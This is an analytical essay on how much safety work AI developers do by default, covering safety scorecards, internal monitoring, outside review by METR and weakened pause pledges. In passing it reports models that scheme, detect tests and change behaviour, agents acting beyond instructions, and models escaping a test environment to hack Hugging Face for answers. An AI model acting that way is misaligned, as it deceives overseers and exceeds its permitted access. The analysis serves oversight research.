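Advisers shouldn't take this freedom too far, because they can sometimes change what they treat as fixed, as Akash objected to Hobbhahn. A good friend would tell the professor to write the review, but to decline today if the professor really won't write it. An adviser can likewise tell an AI developer that it should stop together with its rivals, and that if it won't, it should at least take certain measures. *AI 2040* has roughly this form, with a deal as its main recommendation and a roadmap for companies in a world without one. If an adviser publishes only the fallback advice, a developer can more easily present it as approval.

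Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, would require something similar of developers. If a company defends its work as harm reduction, he thinks it should say openly that nobody has a credible plan for making superintelligence safe, and it should ask for everyone to stop. The condition makes sense as a test of sincerity, because a company that takes part only because the danger would exist anyway loses nothing it claims to care about by asking for a universal stop. Passing the test doesn't prove good faith, since a company could make the statement and carry on as before. A company might also honestly refuse because it believes that its own plan is credible or that a halt would help authoritarian states, but then it is defending its work on those grounds and owes the public the evidence for them.

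The developers' appeals in September only partly met this condition. OpenAI had promised to support international methods for deciding when development "should slow or stop", and Amodei asked governments to help coordinate a slowdown. But Altman said clearly that he was not asking anyone to stop now. Meeting Benson-Tilsen's condition in full would take no computing power, but it could seriously harm a company in other ways. The day after the MisAnthropic Statement appeared, Anthropic began selling shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors might have paid less for those shares if Anthropic had just asked governments to shut down its main business.

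## How much safety work developers do by default

The leading American developers already do, in some form, most of what Hobbhahn recommended. Several of their competitors publish so little about their safety work that outsiders can't tell how much they do.

### The scorecards

The most detailed comparison of companies is the AI Safety Index, which comes out twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of them returned. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. They used absolute standards, so a company couldn't earn a good grade just by being better than its rivals. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

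| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety | Has its own safety framework | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | No | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | No | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Yes | 0 |
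| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | 0 |

No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, the area closest to the concerns of a minimal plan. This area covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of internal use, and its safety research.

The average score across the nine companies is 1.27, and only Meta scores close to that. The top three average 2.32, and the other six average 0.75. A forecast based on a typical developer would underestimate Anthropic's safety work and greatly overestimate Mistral's.

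These grades depend on what companies disclose as well as on what they do, so a company that did good work in secret would score badly. The institute can't verify most of the companies' claims, and it couldn't assess how much they spend protecting model weights because they rarely reveal it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, compares developers' frameworks without grading them. The common elements include plans for internal and external oversight and for revising the policy. But these are intentions, and the policies differ a good deal. Nvidia and Cohere pay more attention to risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Having a framework isn't enough. For example, xAI's has numerical thresholds, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold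 to a decision about release.

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, states that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most risk management was still voluntary, and that testing had become less reliable. According to the press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. A company could therefore run the same tests every year and learn less from them each time.

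### What the leading companies do

The table lists the main items of a minimal plan at the four highest-scoring companies. Most of the evidence comes from the institute's survey and its reading of company documents, but the entries on outside review at Anthropic and OpenAI are from the autumn.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | No survey answer | Avoids training that could disguise reasoning, and tests how well monitors can use it | No survey answer | No survey answer |
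| Monitoring of internal use | Promises to log and search all critical development work | Monitors its standard coding agents | Will add monitoring if a risk assessment calls for it | Promises regular assessments of the risk |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | Strong, according to one reviewer | Yes, with help from Apollo Research | Tracks stealth and awareness of being tested | Framework covers loss of control |
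| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, strong on automated research | Yes, the broadest range | Yes, reported in less detail | Yes, but not for manipulation |
| Security of model weights | Strength unknown | Strength unknown | Targets based on RAND's security levels, strength unknown | Strength unknown |
| Outside review | Six METR staff with employee-like access | Four embedded assessors | Paid testers, whose findings Google summarises | Testers get access before release |

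**Readable reasoning.** The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they supported three principles: models should reason in ways people can understand, developers should avoid training that might teach models to disguise their reasoning, and developers should disclose any training pressure they put on that reasoning. OpenAI endorsed only the second. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, endorsed the first two, and no company endorsed the third.

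OpenAI has nevertheless disclosed a mistake of this kind. It had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, which could have taught them to write reasoning that the grader would score highly. It corrected the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Disclosing and correcting the mistake was good practice, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to much. Hobbhahn wanted developers to make much larger sacrifices to keep reasoning readable. No company promised anything like that in its survey answer, so a plan that secured such a promise would add a lot to what developers do by default.

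OpenAI has gone further in monitoring its internal use of AI than Hobbhahn might have expected in January 2025. It uses one of its most capable reasoning models to review the full record of each standard internal coding agent's work, including private reasoning and tool use. The model alerts the company to actions that may conflict with the user's intentions or with security rules.

A monitor can still miss things. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions have come to light every week or two since late August. Some involved OpenAI agents that reached the open internet without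 the company's knowledge. So a plan that only recommends monitoring is out of date at these two companies, but one that recommends monitoring every agent and regularly paying outsiders to attack the monitors could still change what they do.

**Tests for deceptive behaviour.** OpenAI uses outside specialists for some of this work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that tested for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, and compared the model with earlier models and with unfinished versions of itself. In 2024, Apollo found that several leading models could scheme when researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal.

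Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026 to make stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) an early warning sign. Alibaba did better here than its overall grade suggests, because reviewers thought it was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which undermines these tests most, because a clean result could mean either that the model doesn't scheme or that it recognised the test. One of the institute's reviewers complained that "detection is not prevention", and none of these tests shows what a company would do about a model that failed.

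**Testing for dangerous capabilities** is the most firmly established practice, at least among the leaders. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. The gaps are mostly in expensive tests. None of the nine companies ran human uplift trials on the flagship models that the institute examined. These trials compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

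OpenAI also told the institute that it didn't retrain GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to find out how harmful a determined user could make the model. OpenAI considers this unnecessary for a model whose weights it keeps private, though it did run such tests on models whose weights it released. This argument is reasonable as long as nobody steals the weights.

Hobbhahn considers protecting model weights essential, but nobody outside the companies knows how well they do it. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its targets to RAND's security levels, but setting targets doesn't show that the company meets them. A plan that recommends better security might therefore add a great deal or almost nothing. It would be more useful to recommend that outsiders test the security and publish at least a general verdict.

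Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral often let anyone download the weights of their models. Those weights don't need protection from theft, and any safeguards have to keep working even though users can modify the model.

### Outside review

Developers had used outside testers for years before anyone proposed embedding them. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups tested whether the model could act alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI said in the institute's survey that it gave testers a version without trained refusals and gave at least one tester more than two weeks of continuous access.

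But OpenAI also said that outside tests finished only after it was already using the model widely inside the company. That timing makes sense if the main danger comes from customers, but it is much too late if a misaligned model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company before release, the danger that worries Hobbhahn most.

Anthropic had given METR more information even before the autumn. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

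Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents employee-like access as a way to narrow the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Сизов reported that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

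Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is socially close to the company, and has no power that Anthropic can't revoke. The piece appeared in September, after Amodei promised this access but before Anthropic published the terms. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

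The terms partly address this. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. But Gyges is right about power, because METR can tell the public that a training run is dangerous but can't stop it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to government examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners are backed by a regulator.

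In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

What developers do by default has changed quickly. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy, one of its employees called strong outside auditing a "fabricated option" because no organisation was ready to do it. By October 2026, Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A plan that only recommended outside review would now add little at a company that has signed. A plan could still include more staff, access before a model's first internal use, a promise not to end the arrangement when the findings are unwelcome, or details of how the assessors should work. EconoTimes'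 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Companies that publish little

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework of their own. They have signed shared commitments, but one of the institute's reviewers dismissed these as generic. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and said Mistral's leaders regularly play down the risks of frontier AI.

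The Chinese companies' grades need to be read alongside China's regulations, which require developers to register their algorithms with the government and pass security assessments before offering many services to the public. Penalties for breaking the rules include suspension of the service. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that these requirements may partly explain why the companies publish fewer voluntary commitments. However, the rules aren't a substitute for a plan against misalignment. The institute looked for material on misalignment and found speeches and general guidance about keeping AI under human control, but no binding rules or technical standards.

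Z.ai may do more than it publishes. It has no public plan for monitoring internal use, but it told the institute that it logs all such use, analyses every interaction for abnormal activity and can intervene in suspicious outputs as they appear. Nobody outside the company can check this claim, but if it is true, Z.ai has an item on Hobbhahn's list that a forecaster relying on its public documents would leave out.

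Moonshot, another Chinese company, wasn't in the index. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, and it published the model's weights in November. According to The Next Web, the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

Moonshot's decision was a real safety measure that suits an open model. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove a trained refusal fairly easily, but restoring knowledge the model never acquired takes more work. Whether the release made hacking easier or harder depends on the baseline. The model scores 9.5 points lower on the test than it would have without the removal, but 48 points higher than the model it replaced.

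Even leading developers don't disclose reliably. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier companies are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and didn't mention them in the published summary. The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the summary couldn't have known that the released model differed from the tested one.

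### Staff, money and computing power

Spending would be a better guide to effort than documents, but companies rarely publish it. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described their work as immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. Outsiders therefore have to rely on estimates, such as Olson's very low one.

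Published research gives a rough idea of which companies are working on safety. The institute counted 127 papers since 2023 that might help prevent large-scale harm. The top three companies produced 114 of them, and four of the nine companies produced none. But the count doesn't measure the papers' quality, and a company could do excellent work on its own monitors without publishing it.

Some companies also fund outside safety research. Google DeepMind distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year in safety grants, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. In March 2026, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as one of its main areas. That money also covers health research, and AI resilience includes much besides misalignment.

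No company publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety. The best evidence is still the case of OpenAI's superalignment team, which reportedly received far less computing power than the company had promised. Anyone writing a minimal plan that needs a lot of computing power should assume that the developer won't supply it by default.

### Why companies do any of this

Some safety work also improves the product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. To do this, it restored an earlier version, which it would also need to be able to do in an emergency. Developers also have an ordinary reason to watch for coding agents that ignore instructions, because these agents cause problems for the company's own engineers long before they could threaten humanity.

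Business customers care about some of the same failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models for misuse and resistance to jailbreaks, and VentureBeat reported the results as guidance for companies choosing what to buy. Investors care too, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic spent much of its investor presentation on safety measures before it sold shares to the public. Developers also care about their reputations, and the Future of Life Institute designed its index to make use of this, hoping that visible grades would counteract the pressure to put profit first.

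Many employees also do safety work because they believe in it. Anthropic told the institute that it began as a safety research lab and still had several safety research teams. This belief can motivate research with no obvious commercial use, such as studying models deliberately made deceptive. The law also motivates developers, though mostly to describe their safety work.

These motives don't lead companies to adopt measures that mainly benefit people outside the company. A customer can see that a chatbot refuses to write malware, but can't tell whether a foreign government could steal the weights or whether an internal model has hidden goals. Customers may even prefer a model whose reasoning is unreadable if it is faster and cheaper. The motives also fail when a measure would make a company fall behind its competitors. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Los Angeles Times in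 December 2025, in an interview carried by Magzter, that companies "just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety". That is too sweeping, because the leading companies now do a lot of monitoring and testing, but it does apply to their promises to stop development.

Google DeepMind's first framework said that the company "would put on hold" further work if its safeguards weren't ready. The second said its response "may involve" doing so, and the two most recent versions don't promise it at all. Meta's framework used to require the company to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold, but now says to develop it with mitigations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have also weakened their pledges. During the same period, all four companies expanded or updated their published frameworks.

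OpenAI and Anthropic did delay models this autumn, so developers can make some sacrifices despite commercial pressure. But the pattern is still a fairly good guide to what a plan would add at a leading company. Developers will probably test and monitor their models without much encouragement. They are less likely to protect their weights against states, keep reasoning readable when doing so seriously hurts performance, or decide in advance what result would make them stop.

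### A default that advocates helped to build

People who feared a catastrophe helped found some of these companies, and others persuaded the companies to take the danger seriously. So the safety work a developer does by default is partly the result of earlier attempts to make it do more.

Some critics blame Eliezer Yudkowsky and the effective altruism movement for setting off the race to build advanced AI. In 2025 the researcher David Manheim responded by imagining how AI might have developed without them. In his scenario, Yudkowsky never talks to the future founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, prominent scientists never become worried, and nobody starts a company to build AI safely. Language models appear later, as a dull product of the big cloud companies, which leave guardrails to the customer and rarely pay for human feedback to improve the models' behaviour.

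Businesses in this world still have accidents. For example, a telecom company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. Companies respond with dashboards, access controls and records of what each agent did, and vendors advertise "variance control" because nobody talks about safety. By the time developers start building enormous models, they have much better hardware and spend billions of dollars at once, so abilities rise faster than they did in our world. Nobody notices that the models are misaligned or checks whether they are hiding what they can do.

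Manheim says that a story isn't evidence. He wanted to show that without the people who worried early, there wouldn't necessarily have been more time to solve the problem, because someone would eventually have discovered that bigger models work better.

A commenter doubted that history would have changed so much. Manheim answered that people who say this treat technology as predetermined. He thought Microsoft and Facebook might not have concentrated on language models if they had led the field, and he said solar power had languished for decades when there was little enthusiasm or demand for it. He also rejected the assumption that engineers would have noticed the risks on their own, because the ideas they would have needed came out of a decade of theory and debate. He cited the large differences between companies that did and didn't start with safety in mind as evidence that founders matter.

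The index gives this last point some support. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, the three companies Manheim names as products of early concern about safety, took the top three places. But they are also rich and well established, and people who share their founders' worries chose what the index measures. xAI also fits the theory poorly. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and supported the California safety bill that the governor vetoed, yet his company failed on the index, so a founder's beliefs evidently aren't enough without people and procedures to carry them out.

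Manheim's story is more persuasive about particular measures. Even his careless companies keep logs and restrict what agents can do, because malfunctions cost them money. They don't test for scheming, since they have no concept of it. This fits real developers' commercial motives and suggests that advocacy probably matters most for measures customers would never think to request.

Anyone writing a plan today can still count the results of past advocacy as part of the baseline, just like the laws that earlier plans influenced. Assuming these results will last without further effort is riskier, since the promises to pause didn't last. An adviser can reasonably expect everyone else to keep pressing the companies, and may conclude that their own plan adds almost nothing. If all advisers reason this way and stop pressing, the safety work they were counting on may also end.

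## Whether publishing a plan changes what a developer does

Companies that publish detailed safety plans tend to do more safety work than companies that don't. In the AI Safety Index, for example, the three highest-graded companies all have their own safety frameworks, and two of the three that failed don't. But a company that already cares about safety is more likely to write a framework, so the grades might look much the same if frameworks had no effect. Judging a plan's effect therefore requires knowing what the company would have done without it.

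### An insider's account of Anthropic's policy

Karnofsky gives the fullest account. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, the original safety frameworks, and to pitch it to companies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its policy, and soon began pressing for an overhaul. When Anthropic released the overhauled policy in February 2026, he published his personal view of what the earlier versions had achieved.

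Karnofsky had hoped the policy would act as a "forcing function". A company that has said a model with certain abilities is unsafe without certain safeguards should try hard to have those safeguards ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. This can work even if the company is free to change its promise. Karnofsky says he never counted on such policies to bring about a voluntary pause.

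His best example is resistance to jailbreaks by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak for these purposes if the company had never had something very like the policy. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy put pressure on them to solve the problem.

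Besides inventing the filters, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into its products, keep their running costs low and update them. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Anthropic's models on other platforms ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. In the policy, the company's leaders told all of them that the models should resist jailbreaks, and gave one senior officer the job of following this up. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some teams would have made the effort, and the models would have remained easy to jailbreak.

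This helps to answer Shah's objection that almost every useful safety measure disturbs somebody else's work. The filters disturbed many people's work, and Anthropic installed them anyway. If Karnofsky is right, a policy that the leadership supports can lead to safety measures that a few tolerated employees couldn't get adopted.

Having to explain its decisions also affected what Anthropic did. When it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, it published a report on why it considered them adequate. Karnofsky says that when staff later discussed changing a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Loosening a safeguard now required some justification, even though nobody had promised never to do it.

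The policy's effect on information security was more mixed. Karnofsky credits it with a concerted effort across the company, including faster growth in Anthropic's capacity for security work. It also drew attention to a few measures that seemed especially relevant to protecting model weights, mainly a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes a very large file harder to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

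Staff disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required stopping a sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, and he says Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the limit on outgoing data. The policy therefore seems to have led Anthropic to add a measure it may not have needed for compliance. That measure could still be worth having, but it took time from other security work.

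Karnofsky thinks the policy did harm when Anthropic began preparing for more capable models. People generally understood the higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions that would slow the company just as much. The target was too far out of reach to motivate anyone. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could improve security gradually and hope the deadline didn't arrive.

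The policy also gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude that its models hadn't reached the higher levels, since finding that they had could have forced it to stop. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. A promise can therefore make a company's assessment of danger less reliable, even if nobody lies. An outsider who counted only the safeguards the policy produced would miss this effect.

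Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worthwhile as circumstances change. For Anthropic's own plans, the new policy replaces the old safeguards with a published roadmap of such goals. A team that misses one risks embarrassing the company, annoying its leaders and getting a worse performance review. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic that this will be enough, but says he can't be confident.

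It is hard to know how far to trust Karnofsky's account. He saw decisions that outsiders didn't, and he reports failures as well as successes. But he helped design the policy, worked for the company and is married to its president. The failures he describes were also his reasons for the overhaul he was defending, so reporting them didn't work against his interests in the way that admitting failure usually does. He gives no internal record that would let readers check what Anthropic would have done about jailbreaks without the policy. His account is good evidence that a framework can change conduct at a company where many people already want it to work. He doesn't claim much more than that. If a company's only reason for promising to pause is to look good, he expects the promise to have little or no effect and the company to abandon it once it becomes inconvenient.

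### Promises that companies weakened or didn't keep

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its superalignment team was hard to enforce. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superalignment over four years. That amount would be less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing power once the company acquired more. If its computing power grew tenfold, for example, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

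The team didn't know how to count even this amount. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told them whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total in the last year. OpenAI reviewed its allocations every quarter, and staff could ask for extra chips in between. The sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it.

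Five sources told Kahn that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman. Another said it had existed from the start. Sources also said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. If so, the team's share depended more on his standing with management than on the company's public promise.

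OpenAI told American senators in 2024 that its promise of computing power had always covered safety efforts across the company, and that it was still keeping that promise. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety in general, and it called the new team the company's main research bet. The four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule, and outsiders can't check because it doesn't publish the figures.

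The promise may have done some good. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and the announcement probably helped recruit researchers. But OpenAI already had an alignment team, whose members joined the new one, so only part of the new team's work was additional.

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted longer, but the company removed it before it ever led to a pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. TIME noted that Anthropic's leaders had for years cited the promise as evidence that the company would resist market pressure.

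Some people had relied on the promise. One critic of the change recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, and that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had tied its own hands.

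Nothing ever triggered Anthropic's promise to pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. Fear of having to halt could still have led the company to prepare safeguards early, but Karnofsky doubts that it had much effect. He thinks staff responded mostly to knowing that their leaders had publicly endorsed a goal. Events since February fit his view reasonably well, because Anthropic kept its weapons filters after dropping the promise. It also put off training a model this autumn, although it no longer had a general commitment to pause.

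OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking an internal test of their hacking skills and had escaped the test environment to steal the answers. Fortune reports that OpenAI announced new security protocols together with the pause. The hack is a more obvious cause of the pause than OpenAI's safety framework, and it explains why the company acted that summer, though the framework may have influenced its response.

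### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on subjects such as testing models, protecting weights and reporting safety problems. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all sixteen had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

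The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

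The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators. Low scores here are hard to interpret because a company may have good security and sensibly decline to describe it.

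Some high scores are just as hard to interpret, because a signatory could have earned them without changing anything. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them met those indicators automatically because they had no models that produced either. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do that to advertise.

The most useful comparison is between the seven companies that signed in July 2023, which averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September, which averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them, so having signed can't explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The commitments might still have improved conduct in both groups, but the study can't show this because it has no scores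 from before 2023 and no companies that refused to sign.

### How to separate cause from selection

The difficulty applies to any comparison between companies with plans and companies without them:

*observed gap = effect of the plan + gap that would have existed anyway*

Suppose companies that publish plans carry out 80% of a list of safety measures, and companies that don't publish plans carry out 40%. If the first group would have carried out 75% without any plan, then the plans account for five of the 40 points. (These figures and those in the next example are invented.)

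Plans also look more effective than they are when companies write down what they already do. A company that has tested its models for years can publish a promise to test them and keep it without changing anything. Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals could make this worse. When preparing the roadmap, Anthropic asked who would have to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it was feasible. This is a sensible way to avoid unrealistic goals, but the easiest goals to agree on may be ones that staff would have met anyway. If Anthropic meets nearly all of its goals, readers will learn that it is reliable but may learn very little about what the roadmap changed.

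Comparing how developers change over time would help. Suppose one developer carries out 40% of the measures before adopting a plan and 70% a year later, while a similar developer without a plan goes from 35% to 55%. The first improved by 30 points and the second improved by 20 without a plan, so the best estimate of the plan's effect is 10 points. Comparing only the two developers' final figures would give an estimate of 15 points, and comparing the first developer only with its own past would give 30.

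That estimate assumes the two companies would have improved equally without the plan, which is hard to defend in an industry with so few companies. It will be too low if the second company improved by copying the first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic, which leaves no similar American company to compare them with. New laws and embarrassing accidents also affect several companies at once.

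Dated internal records would provide better evidence. The clearest sign of an effect would be that managers rejected a safeguard as too expensive before the company adopted its policy, then approved it afterwards and gave the policy as their reason. The policy would deserve less credit if engineers had scheduled the work before the company adopted it. METR's staff at Anthropic could look for such records if the terms of their access allow it.

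Before adopting a plan, a company could also list the safety work it already intends to do and give a dated copy to an outsider. It would then find it harder to present old intentions as new achievements. Wang and colleagues make a related proposal that companies publish a report about six months after making commitments, partly to show whether the commitments changed what they did. A report written only afterwards is weaker evidence, because the company would be saying what it would have done without the commitments at a time when it wanted credit for them.

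Researchers could also learn from abandoned promises. If Anthropic's spending on security against state attackers fell after February 2026, that would suggest the old policy had been supporting it. If spending stayed the same, the policy may have mattered less, or the new roadmap may have had the same effect. Researchers could look for similar changes at Google DeepMind and Meta, which have also weakened their promises to stop. They would need staffing and budget figures, which companies rarely publish.

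### Plans by outside researchers

The best-documented case of developers adopting an outside plan is the safety framework. Karnofsky was still outside Anthropic when he and METR promoted the idea, and Anthropic dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023. Other developers, and then lawmakers, adopted the idea too. A small group of outsiders therefore changed what large companies write and, if Karnofsky is right, also changed what Anthropic did.

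The companies did not adopt everything, though. OpenAI, for example, left out the admission of unsafe scaling that METR had wanted. The idea's advocates also took it directly to companies, so publication alone does not explain its success. Most people who post a list of recommendations don't have comparable access.

Hobbhahn's post is a more typical outside plan, and no developer seems to have publicly credited it for a particular decision. The leading companies now do much of what he recommended, but they had other reasons to, including accidents, laws and pressure from rivals. Hobbhahn has probably had more influence through Apollo Research's tests than through his post. If so, the post should get little credit for the measures the companies adopted, even if its advice was sound.

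Karnofsky now expects good practice to spread when committed employees at one company do something valuable in the spirit of its policy and other companies feel pressure to match whatever outsiders can see of it. He used to think that companies would compete over the wording of their policies. His current view suggests that an outside researcher with a cheap new safeguard would do better to find a team willing to try it and publish the result than to persuade every company to promise it in advance, which would take longer and might achieve less.

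### Whether developers need a detailed plan

Rob Bensinger wrote up a challenge to AI developers on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both disagreed with OpenAI's plan to use AI to help align more capable AI, but they strongly praised the company for having a plan and publishing it. They wanted Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

Shah thinks people who make this sort of demand misunderstand how large projects work. In an online exchange about Google DeepMind, he objected to the common claim that every company's safety plan is to have AIs do its alignment research. He compared using AI for research to hiring, saying that a manager wants the best staff available, but calling that the plan would be misleading.

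As evidence, he cited *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper of more than 100 pages that he wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind. It describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train models to be aligned, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. The second is to monitor models and restrict their access, so that even a misaligned model does limited damage.

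A critic replied that neither defence seemed adequate for superintelligence and asked whether Shah had a plan for that. Shah said he didn't think it made sense to have the kind of plan that people worried about AI risk usually mean. His approach was to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He thought the paper's defences could extend to superintelligence, but he expected surprises. He also cited Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that he doubts "surviving worlds have a plan" of the kind Yudkowsky is looking for.

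The critic thought that any large and important project should have a roadmap, and offered to bet at ten to one that efforts such as the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had one early on. Shah answered that in his experience detailed roadmaps suit research projects of up to about ten person-years, but don't suit much larger ones. The critic then defined a roadmap as just a list of the main technical problems with some plausible solutions, and Shah thought the paper already contained one in that sense. By then they disagreed less about planning than about whether the paper's solutions would work.

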